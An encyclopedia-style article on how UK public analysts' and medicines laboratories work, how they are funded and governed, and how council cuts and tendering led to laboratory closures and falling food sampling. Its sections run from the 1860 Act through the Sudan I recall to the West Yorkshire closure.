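# The decline of public food and medicines testing laboratories under budget pressure

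## What public testing laboratories do and who pays for them

Public laboratories test food and medicines for the state to check whether products on sale are safe and match their labels. They work separately from the companies that make and sell those products. In the United Kingdom, local councils appoint public analysts, scientists with a statutory qualification, to direct the chemical testing of food and sign the results. Medicines laboratories work for a national medicines regulator. British food laboratories have shrunk in number, staff and workload since 2010, and other countries have also merged or closed laboratories.

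Laboratories that do public testing may be publicly or privately owned. An official laboratory is one that a food authority has designated to test the samples officers take to enforce food law. The Food Standards Agency (FSA), the food regulator for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, designates most of them, and Food Standards Scotland (FSS) is responsible for those in Scotland. According to the FSA's *Feed and food official laboratories*, a list of the designated sites, the agency owns and operates none of them. Hampshire, Kent and Lancashire county councils run their own laboratories, while Minton, Treharne & Davies in Cardiff and Public Analyst Scientific Services in Wolverhampton are companies.

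The *Food Safety Act 1990* allows council officers to take samples and requires councils to appoint public analysts. *The Food Safety (Sampling and Qualifications) (England) Regulations 2013* set out how an officer divides a sample and what qualification an analyst must hold; Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar regulations. *Regulation (EU) 2017/625 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which Britain kept and amended after leaving the European Union, covers the designation of laboratories and the standards they must meet.

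### The path of one sample

Suppose a council's trading standards officer suspects a butcher of mixing cheap beef into minced lamb. Under section 29 of the Act, the officer may buy a sample of the mince or take one from the shop. If the butcher sells online, the officer may order the mince anonymously, but the council must afterwards tell the butcher that the purchase was an official sample.

The officer then divides the mince into three parts, seals and labels them, gives one to the butcher, sends one for analysis and keeps one. According to Business Companion, a guidance website for traders, the person in charge of the premises chooses which part to keep. The butcher can have the same mince tested elsewhere, and the third part remains in reserve in case the two results disagree. If opening sealed packs would impede the analysis, the officer sorts the packs into three lots instead. If the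 sample cannot practicably be divided, the officer sends all of it to the laboratory and notifies the owner.

The second part goes to the council's public analyst. Part III of the Act requires every food authority to appoint at least one analyst and to pay them an agreed amount. In parts of England with both county and district councils, this duty normally falls on the county. The analyst must hold the Mastership in Chemical Analysis (MChemA), which the Royal Society of Chemistry awards, and may not have a stake in any food business in the area. The authority appoints the individual scientist, not the laboratory that employs them. Anyone who has bought food may also submit a sample to the analyst, who can ask for the fee in advance.

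At the laboratory, staff working under the analyst's direction check the lamb for beef, for example by testing its DNA. Under Regulation 2017/625, an authority may designate only a laboratory that has suitable equipment and enough trained staff, is free from conflicts of interest and can report in good time. The laboratory must also be accredited, which means that an independent body has formally recognised it as competent to perform a named test. Each method needs its own accreditation, so a laboratory with an excellent record on allergens cannot routinely test for pesticide residues as official work until it is accredited for that too. The law allows a few exceptions. In an emergency, an authority may temporarily designate a laboratory for a method outside its accreditation if it is already accredited for a similar one. Another exception covers laboratories that only test meat for *Trichinella*,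 a parasitic worm. The FSA's list includes several of these at meat companies, supervised by a national reference laboratory.

The analyst reports the result in a certificate of analysis. Under section 30 of the Act (*Analysis etc. of samples*, text of 2004), the analyst must sign it personally, even if somebody else did the bench work. In court the certificate is sufficient evidence of the facts stated in it, unless the other side requires the analyst to appear as a witness. The qualification is so demanding because the certificate carries this legal weight. In a response printed in the Food Standards Agency's *Post Implementation Review of the Food Safety (Sampling and Qualifications) (England) Regulations* (2025), Minton, Treharne & Davies argued that an analyst often has to weigh several factors before giving an opinion on whether the food complies with the law, whereas other examiners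 may only need to compare a figure with a limit. The agency knew of no EU member state or other country that had written comparable qualifications for analysts into law.

If the council prosecutes and means to rely on the certificate, the officer may send the third part of the mince to the Government Chemist, a statutory office, and must do so if the court orders it. The butcher can also request this, but the officer may require a contribution to the cost and may refuse if the butcher will not agree to pay. The Government Chemist (2015) calls this work referee analysis, which is expert testing and interpretation by an independent third party when an authority's result and a trader's result disagree.

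### Different samples, different laboratories

The butcher's mince is an enforcement sample, because the officer took it under a legal procedure that allows the result to be used in court. A surveillance sample is meant to show what is on the market. Since 2020 the FSA has run a yearly surveillance programme, buying food from shops to test suspicions about where safety or labelling problems may lie. A bad result helps the agency decide where to look, but an officer will usually need to take a formal sample before anyone prosecutes. The same official laboratories test both kinds of sample, and the distinction mainly affects who decides to take the sample and who pays for it.

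Public analysts test the chemical composition of food and check whether its label is accurate. The Food Standards Agency's *Public Analyst Official Laboratory System* (2022), a paper for the agency's board, attributes most microbiological testing, such as tests for bacteria, to the UK Health Security Agency in England and Public Health Wales in Wales. In those laboratories, a food examiner signs the certificate instead of a public analyst. Food examiners need a listed qualification and at least three years' experience of examining food. The agency lists the four Scottish council laboratories, in Aberdeen, Dundee, Edinburgh and Glasgow, for both kinds of work, along with those of Hampshire and Lancashire.

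Northern Ireland has a public health laboratory in Belfast for microbiology but no public analyst laboratory. Because EU food law still largely applies there, its official samples cannot go to Great Britain for testing. Most chemical samples go to EU laboratories instead, several of which belong to the commercial testing group Eurofins.

National reference laboratories, each designated for one field of testing, support the official laboratories by developing methods, giving advice and running proficiency tests. In these tests, several laboratories analyse comparable material so that the organiser can see whose results are out of line. An official laboratory must take part when a reference laboratory asks, and it can lose its designation if it performs badly and does not correct the problem. Reference laboratories rarely test councils' samples themselves. The FSA's paper attributed this to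 the high price of the analyses, which are complex and have few private customers. As a result, the reference laboratories had spare capacity that councils could hardly use.

### Capacity and capability

Official discussions of these laboratories distinguish between capacity, which is how many samples the system can test, including in an emergency, and capability, which is the kinds of test it can perform reliably. The Food Standards Agency also counts affordability as part of capability, which is sensible because councils won't detect fraud with tests they can't afford to use.

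A testing system can lack capability (the means to do a particular test) without lacking capacity (the means to do enough tests), and vice versa. In 2022 no official laboratory in Great Britain could test food for genetically modified organisms, and every such sample went to the EU. Idle equipment for allergen testing could not have filled that gap in capability. Capacity runs short when many laboratories can do a test but an incident brings in hundreds of suspect products in a week. The extra testing that the system can add quickly in such a week is its surge capacity. Closing a laboratory may reduce surge capacity even if every test is still available elsewhere.

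Capability is also easier to check than capacity, because the FSA can ask the laboratories which tests they offer. *Phase 2* (2019), a review the FSA commissioned from the consultancy EY, found no agreed way to measure capacity and concluded that the national authorities could not assess it accurately, as they would need to do to make up a shortfall.

### Who pays for food testing

Councils pay for most of this testing, sample by sample. A council typically appoints its public analyst through a tender, then buys individual tests from the analyst's laboratory. In a survey of councils in England and Wales in early 2022, the Food Standards Agency (FSA) found that an allergen test usually cost £100 to £150 and a meat species test £150 to £200, before tax and delivery. The FSA buys some surveillance testing and pays for the national reference laboratories. In 2022 it gave the public analysts'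 laboratories no direct funding to maintain their capacity or capability, a gap it set out to narrow with targeted grants.

Payment by the sample suits councils, which pay only for what they use, but it suits laboratories less well because their instruments, accreditation and trained scientists cost much the same whether ten samples arrive in a year or a thousand. A rarely used test can therefore lose money even when everybody agrees that the country should have it. The FSA's paper reported that laboratories were dropping such tests for this reason.

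EY described two UK-wide surveillance programmes organised by central bodies, one for residues of veterinary medicines and one for pesticides. The agriculture industry pays for the veterinary medicines programme and shares the cost of the pesticides programme with government. Neither programme depends on how many samples a council decides to take, so laboratory funding need not be tied to local budgets.

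### The medicines counterpart

An official medicines control laboratory is a public laboratory that tests medicines for a national regulator, independently of the manufacturer. Its scientists check whether a tablet contains the right ingredient in the right amount, whether impurities stay within limits and whether the tablet dissolves as it should. They compare the results with the specification the regulator approved, or with a pharmacopoeia, an official collection of quality standards for medicines. Some samples come from pharmacies and wholesalers as routine surveillance, and others from inspectors or customs officers who suspect a fake. Vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma often receive closer attention because biological products vary more between batches than ordinary chemical ones. European law allows authorities to require a laboratory to check each batch of these products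 before the manufacturer sells it. In the UK the regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, and the Government Chemist also has a referee role for medicines under the Medicines Act 1968.

Taxes and industry fees both pay for this work, in proportions that differ between countries. Manufacturers commonly pay for batch checks, so a laboratory's income from them rises and falls with production. Manufacturers don't pay directly for routine surveillance, so the regulator has to fund it from its general budget, which may come from the treasury, from company fees for licences and inspections, or from both. Fees raise a concern because the regulated industry then pays for part of its own supervision, but the regulator that needs the tests normally also controls a budget for them.

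### Legal duty and local money

In food testing, one set of bodies is responsible for laboratory capacity and another pays for it. Article 5 of Regulation 2017/625, *Official Controls and Other Official Activities*, requires the responsible authorities to "have, or have access to, an adequate laboratory capacity". EY interpreted the law as making the FSA and FSS responsible for ensuring that the UK has enough capacity and capability. But an authority can have "access" to a laboratory without owning or funding one, and "adequate" is hard to enforce because there is no agreed way to measure capacity.

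A recent amendment has loosened a neighbouring provision. An earlier text of the chapter *Sampling, analyses, tests and diagnoses* (2023) stated that authorities "shall" designate official laboratories, but since 10 February 2025 the word for Great Britain has been "may". The change is probably smaller than it looks, because the new wording also allows for plant health officers who carry out some tests outside a laboratory, and the general duty in Article 5 remains.

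Councils must appoint a public analyst but have much more freedom over how often to use one. Under section 29 an officer "may" buy a sample, and under section 30 the officer sends it to the analyst "if he considers" that it needs analysis. Responding to the consultation on the 2013 regulations, the Public Analyst Service Ltd told the Food Standards Agency that an FSS audit in Scotland had found councils without a public analyst, despite the duty to appoint one. A council that does appoint an analyst can still send very few samples, which reduces the laboratory's income.

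The Act also does not require a council to own a laboratory. A council can close its laboratory and still meet its duty by appointing an analyst who works elsewhere, but the country then has one fewer laboratory. The council makes that decision, while the FSA is still responsible for whether enough laboratories remain.

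## How the British network was built and opened to competition, 1860 to 2009

Local authorities have chosen and paid public analysts since the profession began. Parliament first allowed them to appoint analysts in 1860 but did not clearly require every authority to do so until 1899.

### From scandal to duty

In the early 1850s Arthur Hill Hassall, a London physician, examined shop-bought food under a microscope and found alum in bread and red lead in cayenne pepper. *The Lancet*, a medical journal, published his results with the names of the sellers, and a committee of MPs began taking evidence in 1855. John Postgate, a surgeon, was lobbying for a law around the same time. Duncan Campbell, in a short history of the profession for *Chemistry World*, credits him with the title "public analyst". In 1858 a druggist's assistant in Bradford sold arsenic by mistake instead of the powdered gypsum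 that a sweet-maker used to save on sugar, and about 20 people died.

The Act of 1860 made it illegal to sell adulterated food and let local authorities appoint analysts, but it gave no official the power to take samples. Analysts had to wait for a customer to complain and pay for a test. Griffin's presentation *The public analyst service* attributes the Act's early failure to a lack of recognised methods, poor knowledge of what food normally contained, legal weaknesses and badly qualified appointees. Where traders had mixed something into a food for years, expert witnesses could also argue at length over whether the mixture was adulterated.

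A second Act, in 1872, gave inspectors the power to take samples, and authorities began to hire analysts. The Medical Officer of Health for Clerkenwell, in London, reported that the local board had decided to appoint an analyst for £100 a year, with no additional fees. The analyst would therefore earn the same however many samples were tested, whereas a council today pays for each test.

The 1872 Act still did not define adulteration. Twenty-five analysts met in London in August 1874, founded the Society of Public Analysts and soon began to draw up their own definitions. They also had few analytical methods. As Campbell points out, a chemist could hardly prove that a dairyman had watered his milk when nobody had established what genuine milk contained.

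Section 6 of the *Sale of Food and Drugs Act, 1875*, which the Irish Statute Book still carries, made it an offence to sell food that was not "of the nature, substance, and quality" the buyer had asked for, with a fine of up to £20. Prosecutors no longer had to show that the food was harmful, so a seller could be convicted for giving watered-down milk to a customer who had asked for milk. The Act also let medical officers, several kinds of inspector and police constables collect samples, and required them to send suspect ones to an analyst.

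Section 10 of the Act allowed an authority to appoint an analyst, but required it to do so only when a post fell vacant or when the Local Government Board, the central department that supervised local authorities, demanded it. A further Act in 1899, also in the Irish Statute Book, made appointment compulsory and allowed central government to step in where an authority did nothing. Central government could also have samples analysed itself, charge the fee to the local authority and leave it with the same duty to prosecute as if the sample had been its own. Analysts now had a guaranteed employer, but the duty to appoint them probably worked only because it came with officers who had sampling powers and an offence that could be proved, both of which the analysts appointed after 1860 had lacked.

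The *Sale of Food and Drugs Act 1875* also required each analyst to report every quarter how many articles he had tested, the result of each and what he had been paid. Authorities had to send these reports to the Local Government Board once a year.

### A referee for disputed results

When the inspector's chemist and the shopkeeper's chemist disagreed, a court had no good way to choose between them. A parliamentary committee therefore proposed a central referee in 1874, according to a slide presentation by the Government Chemist (2025). It had in mind the government's chemists at Somerset House in London. Their laboratory began in 1842 by checking tobacco for adulteration to protect tax revenue, according to LGC's *Our history*.

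Section 22 of the 1875 Act let magistrates send a disputed sample to Somerset House at the request of either side. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, a minister explained in 1880 that the section let the court get an independent scientific opinion when it wanted one, but gave nobody a right of appeal against a public analyst. The post of Government Chemist dates from 1909, according to *Our history*, a page from NML, the national measurement laboratory that now houses the office.

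The Government Chemist's *Review 2009* describes a dispute that reached the referee over imported roasted pistachios. The legal limit for aflatoxin B1, a cancer-causing mould toxin, was 2 micrograms per kilogram. The public analyst found 8.0, give or take 2.2, in one portion. The importer's laboratory found 2.5, give or take 0.6, a range that reaches just below the limit. Mould grows in patches, so portions of the same consignment may contain different amounts of toxin. The referee typically tests each portion three times on each of three days, alongside material spiked with a known amount of toxin to show how much the method recovers.

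Such work cost far more than the £250 the Government Chemist then charged, and central government paid the rest. The Government Chemist received only seven formal cases in 2009. The part of the system that rarely received samples therefore had a central budget, while the laboratories that tested food every day depended on what councils sent them.

### Accreditation and tendering

Laboratories in the network were unevenly equipped even in its settled years. The *British Food Journal Volume 56 Issue 3 1954* (1954) reported that the government had accepted that some public analysts lacked equipment they needed, and had amended a food bill so that their samples would go to the analyst for another area. MPs debated a similar rule for the Food Safety Act 1990, in amendments printed in Hansard (1990). Passing samples on is sensible as long as another laboratory still offers the missing test.

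Donald Thompson, a junior agriculture minister, said the government would not interfere in how a council funded its public analyst or what priority it gave the analyst's work (Hansard, 1988). Two years later the new Act widened the enforcement task and, according to Campbell, put more emphasis on inspecting and sampling where food is made. MPs considered a clause that would have required ministers to estimate what councils needed to carry out the Act and consult them on the cost each year (Hansard, 1990), but the Act contains no such clause. The government promised about £30 million, which the Labour MP Harry Cohen questioned in the same day's debate.

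Accreditation then added to the laboratories' costs. In 1992 an MP asked for money to help public analysts' laboratories through the national accreditation scheme. The minister replied that the government would not subsidise it and that laboratories should recover the cost from their customers (Hansard 1992). Accreditation was only good practice until a European directive, 93/99/EEC, made it a condition of official food testing from 1 November 1998. By March 1999 the food safety minister, Jeff Rooker, knew of no appointed public analyst laboratory without it (Hansard 1999).

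The directive raised standards and made them more uniform, as intended. It also meant that even the smallest laboratory had to pay to meet them and try to recover the cost from councils. Neither minister gave a figure for that cost.

Competition came from a wider policy of compulsory tendering for council services. Laws of 1980 and 1988 applied it to manual services such as cleaning, and the government planned to extend it to professional services from 1996, according to *Tendering Increases Inequality & Poverty* (1995), from the newsletter Public Service Action, which campaigned against the policy. Public analysts were a small professional service, and it is uncertain whether compulsory tendering ever applied to them directly, but councils did come to appoint them by tender.

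There was a case for competition. The Elliott Review (2013), which the government commissioned after traders passed off horse meat as beef, found that private laboratories had become more efficient by bringing analysts together in teams and making better use of buildings and equipment. But a council laboratory that lost a neighbouring county's contract had fewer samples over which to spread much the same costs. The review also raised the concern that market forces alone would lead to wholly private provision.

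### The sale of the Government Chemist's laboratory

The Laboratory of the Government Chemist already earned most of its income from fees. Hansard (1994) records Michael Heseltine, the trade minister, telling MPs that the laboratory faced competition and a shrinking workload, and that it could raise capital and find new customers more easily outside government. He first favoured an independent company that would not distribute profits, because the laboratory's impartiality was a key asset, but he would consider a suitable buyer.

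On 31 March 1996 the government sold the Laboratory of the Government Chemist to a company formed by its managers and staff, the Royal Society of Chemistry and the investment firm 3i. The buyers were to pay £360,000, according to Hansard's *Laboratory of the Government Chemist*. But trading was worse than expected, and the department had already received payments for work the laboratory had yet to do. As a result, the department instead paid the buyers a net £369,000, according to a later answer. It also agreed to pay them £1.96 million to take over building repairs and the separation of a shared site, which the government would otherwise have had to fund, and guaranteed the company work on chemical measurement. The minister maintained that the sale was good value.

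The role of referee survived privatisation because food law gives it to the Government Chemist rather than to the laboratory, as Hansard (1994) recorded before the sale. The laboratory's chief executive kept the title of Government Chemist. Privatisation created a new risk, however, because a company that sells tests to food businesses might later have to act as referee on a sample it had already tested.

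The *Review 2009* describes such a case. A port health authority's test of frozen prawns from India had indicated a banned antibiotic. The importer split its own portion between two laboratories, one of which, the privatised company LGC, was not told that its piece came from an official sample. When the third portion arrived for referee analysis, the Government Chemist assigned staff who had not handled the earlier piece and kept its result from them. They found no residue above the level their method could detect, which favoured the importer. The safeguard worked, but it depended on somebody telling the office about the sample's history in time.

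### Sudan I and the network in an emergency

Sudan I is a red dye used in waxes, oils and shoe polish. It is illegal in food because it may contribute to cancer. From July 2003, all hot chilli powder entering the European Union had to be tested for it. The law firm CMS's *Legal implications of Sudan I recall* notes that the food manufacturer Premier Foods had reportedly received one contaminated batch before then. The powder went into Worcester sauce, which went into other companies' soups and ready meals. Nobody noticed the dye until a consignment of the sauce reached Italy.

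The Food Standards Agency obtained a first list of affected products on the evening of 17 February 2005 and published it the next day. By 24 February the list had grown to 474 products, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2005), and more than 150 smaller companies had withdrawn products. FoodNavigator's *New test cuts sudan risk in food chain* (2005) later put the total at over 600. Council officers across the country visited premises, checked records and took samples, the Food Standards Agency (2005) reported.

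The agency and councils were already testing over 1,000 products a year for Sudan I, so nobody had to develop a method during the crisis. Those tests had still failed to detect the dye in the sauce for well over a year, and laboratory work alone could not have produced the list of products. According to agency figures reported in The Grocer, a trade magazine, the seasoning mix contained 80 milligrams of dye per kilogram and the finished sauce contained 3. A ready meal made with a spoonful of the sauce contained even less, and some tests could not detect it. Officials therefore had to trace the powder through company records.

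The Sudan I emergency is good evidence that the network had the right test and officers everywhere who could respond. It is much weaker evidence about surge capacity, because the ministerial statement did not give the number of samples tested during it. FoodNavigator's *More risk control of supply chain needed says Sudan 1 panel* (2007) reported that an independent panel described the impact on councils and the agency as major.

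### The decline before 2010

By then the network had been shrinking for about a decade. *Support For Public Analysts*, a parliamentary motion by the MP Willie Rennie (2008), praised analysts in December 2008 for their part in that month's recall of contaminated Irish pork. It also reported that 11 laboratories had closed in 13 years and 24 were left, which implies there were about 35 in 1995 if none opened in between.

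The number of analysts fell faster than the number of laboratories. The president of the Association of Public Analysts, their professional body, claimed in Food Manufacture's *Shortages of public analysts threaten industry's ability to detect food fraud* (2008) that it had halved to 39 in just over ten years. When MPs debated the service in June 2009, the Conservative spokesman, Penning (2009), in *Public Analysts Service*, had a figure of 41 in his notes but was told during his speech that it was 38. On these figures, the average laboratory went from a little over two analysts to about one and a half, so many of the remaining laboratories would have struggled to replace someone who retired.

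All these numbers come from the profession or from politicians sympathetic to it, and there are few official figures to check them against. When Rooker was asked in 1999 how many public analysts there had been in each year since 1989, he said the government held no central list, though it did have a list of accredited laboratories, which it had to send to Brussels. According to Hansard's *Food Sampling*, it also held no figures on what councils spent on food control. The ministry evidently monitored sampling rates, because it sent written reminders to councils that tested too little, but it had never used its power under the 1990 Act to take action against a council.

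The government had set up an independent review of public analyst services under Alan Turner in April 1998 (Hansard, 1998) and received many detailed recommendations that October. Penning, an opposition politician making a case, told the Commons in 2009 that ministers had implemented none of them. He also complained that a second review, which the Food Standards Agency had begun two years earlier, was still unpublished.

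The decline therefore began well before the council cuts of the 2010s. Rennie's figures work out at a little under one closure a year, or roughly 3 per cent of the remaining laboratories. By about 2024 Campbell counted nine in the UK, down from Rennie's 24. That is again a loss of about one a year, but roughly 6 per cent of a smaller network. The counts do not fit together well. Campbell mentions six closures in England since 2010, which leaves much of the drop unexplained. *We should do more to combat food fraud* (2013), from SCI, a society for applied chemistry, still found 17 laboratories outside Scotland in April 2013. The decline before 2010 is therefore better established than any change in its speed afterwards.

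## Council cuts and laboratory closures, 2010 to 2019

The UK had 20 public analysts' laboratories in 2010 and nine in 2021, according to Jane White, then president of the Association of Public Analysts, who gave the figures at a conference (Food Safety News, *Impact of COVID-19 and Brexit on public analysts and food safety testing*). None of these laboratories closed between 2019 and 2023, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Update on GB Official Laboratories Capability Building* (2023). Nearly all the losses therefore came in the 2010s, while councils were cutting their spending.

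### Counting laboratories and analysts

The ownership figures are the clearest. The Food Standards Agency (FSA) told its board in 2022 that councils had owned seven of the nine laboratories in England and Wales in 2013, and now owned three of the remaining five. White's count of nine laboratories for 2021 is made up of those five and four more in Scotland.

Other counts differ because some people counted owners and others counted sites. In *Modernising the Public Analyst Service*, a slide presentation from about 2014, Liz Moran listed six council laboratories in England and four in Scotland. Her employer, Public Analyst Scientific Services, had three sites in England, and another company had two in Wales. That makes 15 sites with 12 owners. In October 2013 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found nine laboratories in England after four closures in two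 years, in *Food safety and authenticity in the processed meat supply chain*. The office was probably counting sites, because Moran also listed nine sites in England.

The National Audit Office's *Ensuring food safety and standards* (2019) counted five laboratories in England, apparently by owner rather than by site. A year earlier, FoodQualityNews' *Public Analyst function to end at West Yorkshire lab* had listed four council laboratories in England and one company with two sites. Between 2014 and 2018, the number of sites in England fell from nine to six, and the number of owners from seven to five.

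White's figure of 20 for 2010 was probably a count of sites. If her figure of nine was too, the UK lost five sites by 2014 and six afterwards. Three of the later six were council laboratories, in Staffordshire, West Yorkshire and Worcestershire. The other three would be sites that companies closed while still operating elsewhere. SCI's April 2013 figure of 17 laboratories outside Scotland is close to the 2010 level and was probably out of date.

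The number of public analysts fell more slowly. White's figures for 2021 add up to 23 analysts, and she recalled that there had been 37 about ten years earlier. Food Safety News reported some of these figures as numbers of laboratories, but they fit her other figures only if they count analysts. The National Audit Office reported that the number of analysts in England fell from 40 in 2010 to 29 in 2013. These were almost certainly UK totals, because a year later Moran counted 27 in the whole UK, of whom 17 worked in England.

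In 2021, nine laboratories had 23 analysts, an average of about two and a half each, compared with about one and a half in 2008. The remaining laboratories could therefore cope with a retirement better than many earlier ones, but the country had far fewer scientists who could sign a certificate of analysis.

### How far sampling fell

Councils across the UK took 92,122 official samples in 2010/11 and 68,471 in 2014/15, according to Association of Public Analysts figures reported by FoodQualityNews. The decline had begun earlier. The National Audit Office reported 78,650 samples in 2011/12, more than a quarter fewer than in 2009/10, which implies a 2009/10 total of at least 105,000. ARC2020, a website about food and farming policy, reported that the yearly fall slowed from 14.6 per cent in 2011/12 to 6.8 per cent in 2012/13.

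These totals include microbiological samples, which outside Scotland mostly go to public health laboratories. The chemical, compositional and authenticity samples that public analysts depend on fell much further. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, they fell from 28,865 in 2013/14 to 10,398 in 2019, according to the Food Standards Agency, while microbiological sampling stayed steadier. The agency describes these figures as samples in its text but as analyses in its chart heading. One sample can need several analyses, so the decline is more certain than the exact number of samples.

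That fall is 64 per cent. The FSA has also reported falls of 71.7 and 79.1 per cent, which measure different things. The 71.7 per cent fall covers only enforcement samples in England from 2014 to 2019. The 79.1 per cent fall is an average for England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The text of the agency's 2022 paper dates that fall from 2016, but the chart caption gives 2014 to 2021. If the caption is right, the period ends during the pandemic, when many officers had stopped sampling. If the agency averaged the three national percentages, Northern Ireland counts as much as England, which is far larger.

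| Samples | Area | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All official samples | UK | 2010/11 to 2014/15 | 92,122 to 68,471 (down 26%) | FoodQualityNews |
| Hygiene and standards | England | 2012-13 to 2017-18 | 46,512 to 30,744 (down 34%) | National Audit Office |
| Non-microbiological | England, Wales and Northern Ireland | 2013/14 to 2019 | 28,865 to 10,398 (down 64%) | Food Standards Agency |
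| Non-microbiological, enforcement only | England | 2014 to 2019 | Down 71.7% | Food Standards Agency |
| Non-microbiological, enforcement only | England, Wales and Northern Ireland | 2014 to 2021, or "since 2016" | Down 79.1% on average | Food Standards Agency |

The averages also hide large differences between councils. In 2017-18, 16 English councils took no food samples of any kind.

### How a budget cut closes a laboratory

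The National Audit Office reported in 2019 that English councils had cut their spending by 28.6 per cent in real terms between 2010-11 and 2017-18. Demand for social care and other services rose over the same period, and central government did not reserve any council funding for food work. Councils' spending on food hygiene fell by 19 per cent between 2012-13 and 2017-18, according to the same report. Council accounts do not list spending on food standards separately. This is the work on composition and labelling that produces most of a public analyst's samples. Staffing figures suggest that councils cut this work more than hygiene. Standards staff fell from 0.94 to 0.52 per 1,000 food businesses, while hygiene staff fell from 2.75 to 2.40.

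The remaining officers had more inspections than they could manage. In 2017-18 English councils carried out 37 per cent of the food standards checks that were due. A national code of practice sets how often officers should check each business but, as White noted, a council must have a sampling plan but need not take any samples. Council officers told the auditors that sampling took a lot of time and that they prioritised inspections.

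Price probably influenced which samples councils cut. Public Health England, then the national public health agency, gave them credits that covered transport and laboratory work for microbiological tests. Councils had to pay for chemical tests themselves, and they cut samples for those tests most. Price is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since standards officers also told the auditors that hygiene work tended to come first because failures there are more visible and may endanger health sooner.

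White described two costs that do not fall when a laboratory receives fewer samples. The yearly accreditation visit costs more when a laboratory has many accredited tests, and staff must keep taking part in proficiency tests even for methods nobody orders. Her laboratory in Glasgow had developed tests for genetically modified food and paid to validate them, then found that nobody wanted to send samples.

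Suppose a laboratory spends £900,000 a year on staff, premises, instruments and accreditation, plus £40 on each sample. If the number of samples it tests falls from 10,000 to 4,000 a year, the fixed cost per sample rises from £90 to £225 and the full cost from £130 to £265.

If this laboratory keeps its price at £130, it earns £520,000 from the 4,000 samples, spends £1,060,000 and loses £540,000 a year. If it raises its price to £265, a council with £13,000 to spend can buy 49 tests instead of 100, and the cost per sample rises again. The incentives are also poor, because a customer council saves £130 by not sending a sample but the laboratory saves only £40, and the council that owns the laboratory has to cover the other £90.

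A laboratory under budget pressure can drop rarely used tests, which saves on accreditation but leaves a gap in what the country can test for. It can look for private customers, but White said that conflict-of-interest rules prevented laboratories from accepting work from businesses in the areas where they help to enforce the law. It can also cut staff, but eventually too few remain to do the work. If these measures are not enough, the owner closes the laboratory and sends its own samples elsewhere.

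Closures reduce the cost per sample at the laboratories that take on the extra work. Suppose two identical laboratories each test 4,000 samples at a cost of £265 per sample. If one closes and the other takes all its samples, the remaining laboratory's cost per sample falls to £152.50. That laboratory may be financially stronger than either was before, but the country has lost instruments and staff that it could have used in an emergency.

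Budget cuts were only one cause of the decline. Laboratories were already closing before 2010, and the National Audit Office attributed part of the early fall in sampling to better co-ordination and targeting. In its 2022 paper, the FSA blamed the closures on competitive tendering as well as shrinking budgets, and noted that a single private supplier by then did most of the testing in England and Wales.

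Moran's presentation shows the scale of the competition that small council laboratories faced. Public Analyst Scientific Services, which belongs to Eurofins, worked for more than 150 councils. Its Wolverhampton laboratory, completed in 2012, shared a building with a Eurofins business that tested food for companies, and the site had more than 220 staff and a turnover of £14 million. The company could therefore spread the cost of expensive instruments over commercial work as well as council samples. The six English council laboratories had ten public analysts between them.

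### The end of the national sampling programme

For several years, FSA funding partly offset the cuts. From 2003-04 the FSA funded a co-ordinated programme of food standards sampling. Each year it chose priority foods and tests, and councils bid for money to do the testing. For 2013-14 it kept back a tenth of the sampling budget for risks that might emerge during the year. The programme cost £2.2 million in 2013-14, its most expensive year, and about £9.5 million in total from 2011-12 until it ended in 2016-17.

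The £2.2 million was a large sum for this small market. If all of it went on analysis, it would buy 11,000 tests at £200 each, a price at the upper end of what councils later reported paying for a meat species test. In 2019 councils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland took only 10,398 non-microbiological samples.

The FSA gave different but compatible reasons for ending the programme. The National Audit Office reported in 2019 that the agency could not get a full picture of sampling, which limited its ability to draw firm conclusions about risks. In 2022 the agency told its board that the programme had been complex and poor value for money, and had not delivered the outcomes it wanted.

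National data on food testing were incomplete because councils could choose whether to enter their results in the UK Food Surveillance System, and in 2013 only a third of English councils did so. The main obstacle was the cost of upgrading their computer systems. The Food Standards Agency offered each council up to £2,000 towards this and took use of the database into account when awarding money for sampling. Participation later rose to more than half, but fell to 52 per cent after the agency announced in 2017 that it would replace the system. By June 2019 the agency had not said when it would do so.

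Poor data made the programme less useful for surveillance, but its funding also kept laboratories in work. The FSA indirectly acknowledged this in its 2022 paper, which attributes the fall in sampling partly to the end of the programme and states that many councils struggled to replace the funding. In 2019, Kate Thompson, director for Wales at the Chartered Institute of Environmental Health, called on the agency to restore its support for sampling, according to Footprint's *Food safety and standards under "strain" as checks are missed*.

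It is uncertain how much of the decline resulted from the programme's end, because sampling had been falling quickly before the FSA withdrew the money. The 64 per cent fall also exaggerates the underlying trend. It is measured from 2013/14, a commonly used starting point but also the year in which the programme spent most, to a year in which the programme no longer existed.

### The closure in West Yorkshire

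Five councils ran West Yorkshire Analytical Services, a public laboratory, through a joint committee. Its lead public analyst, Duncan Campbell, told FoodQualityNews that the number of samples from West Yorkshire had fallen by two-thirds in ten years. The committee required the laboratory to break even. Campbell and his colleagues tried to win more private customers, but he said they could not do so quickly enough to replace the lost council spending.

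In autumn 2017 the committee's councillors asked for a review. Officials considered whether to keep the laboratory as it was, close part of it or close it altogether. According to Campbell, they expected it to lose more than £100,000 a year and the loss to grow. In December the councillors provisionally chose partial closure, and they confirmed this in January 2018 after consulting staff and trade unions. The laboratory stopped accepting official food samples at the end of February and was due to end its public analyst work by 31 March, with the loss of six posts. Its environmental and toxicology work continued, as did food testing for private companies and informal testing for councils.

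Susan Betteridge, the director of the joint service, said that the deficit was destabilising the committee's other services and that councillors believed other laboratories could meet the needs of their trading standards officers. Both are reasonable grounds for a council to close a laboratory. The five councils would have been paying to maintain testing that benefited the whole country, while other councils sent few samples or none.

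Campbell objected that nobody was making the decision for the country as a whole. He said councils had closed laboratories in Staffordshire, Taunton, Durham, Leicester, Liverpool and Cardiff in the same way, each deciding locally and then sending its samples elsewhere. He worried that the private companies might also leave if the work became unprofitable. As head of the laboratory, he had an interest in keeping it open, but the FSA later warned its board of much the same risk.

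The laboratory closed even though its tests were finding problems. From April to the end of 2017, 47 per cent of the enforcement samples from West Yorkshire were unsatisfactory. Campbell attributed this to a fairly comprehensive sampling programme that used intelligence about likely problems, and to his own freedom to look for things he thought important, rather than to unusually bad local food. A company under contract can offer the same tests, but the National Audit Office warned in 2013 that closures made it harder for councils to plan their sampling with a scientific adviser who knew the area.

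### Early warnings and the Elliott Review

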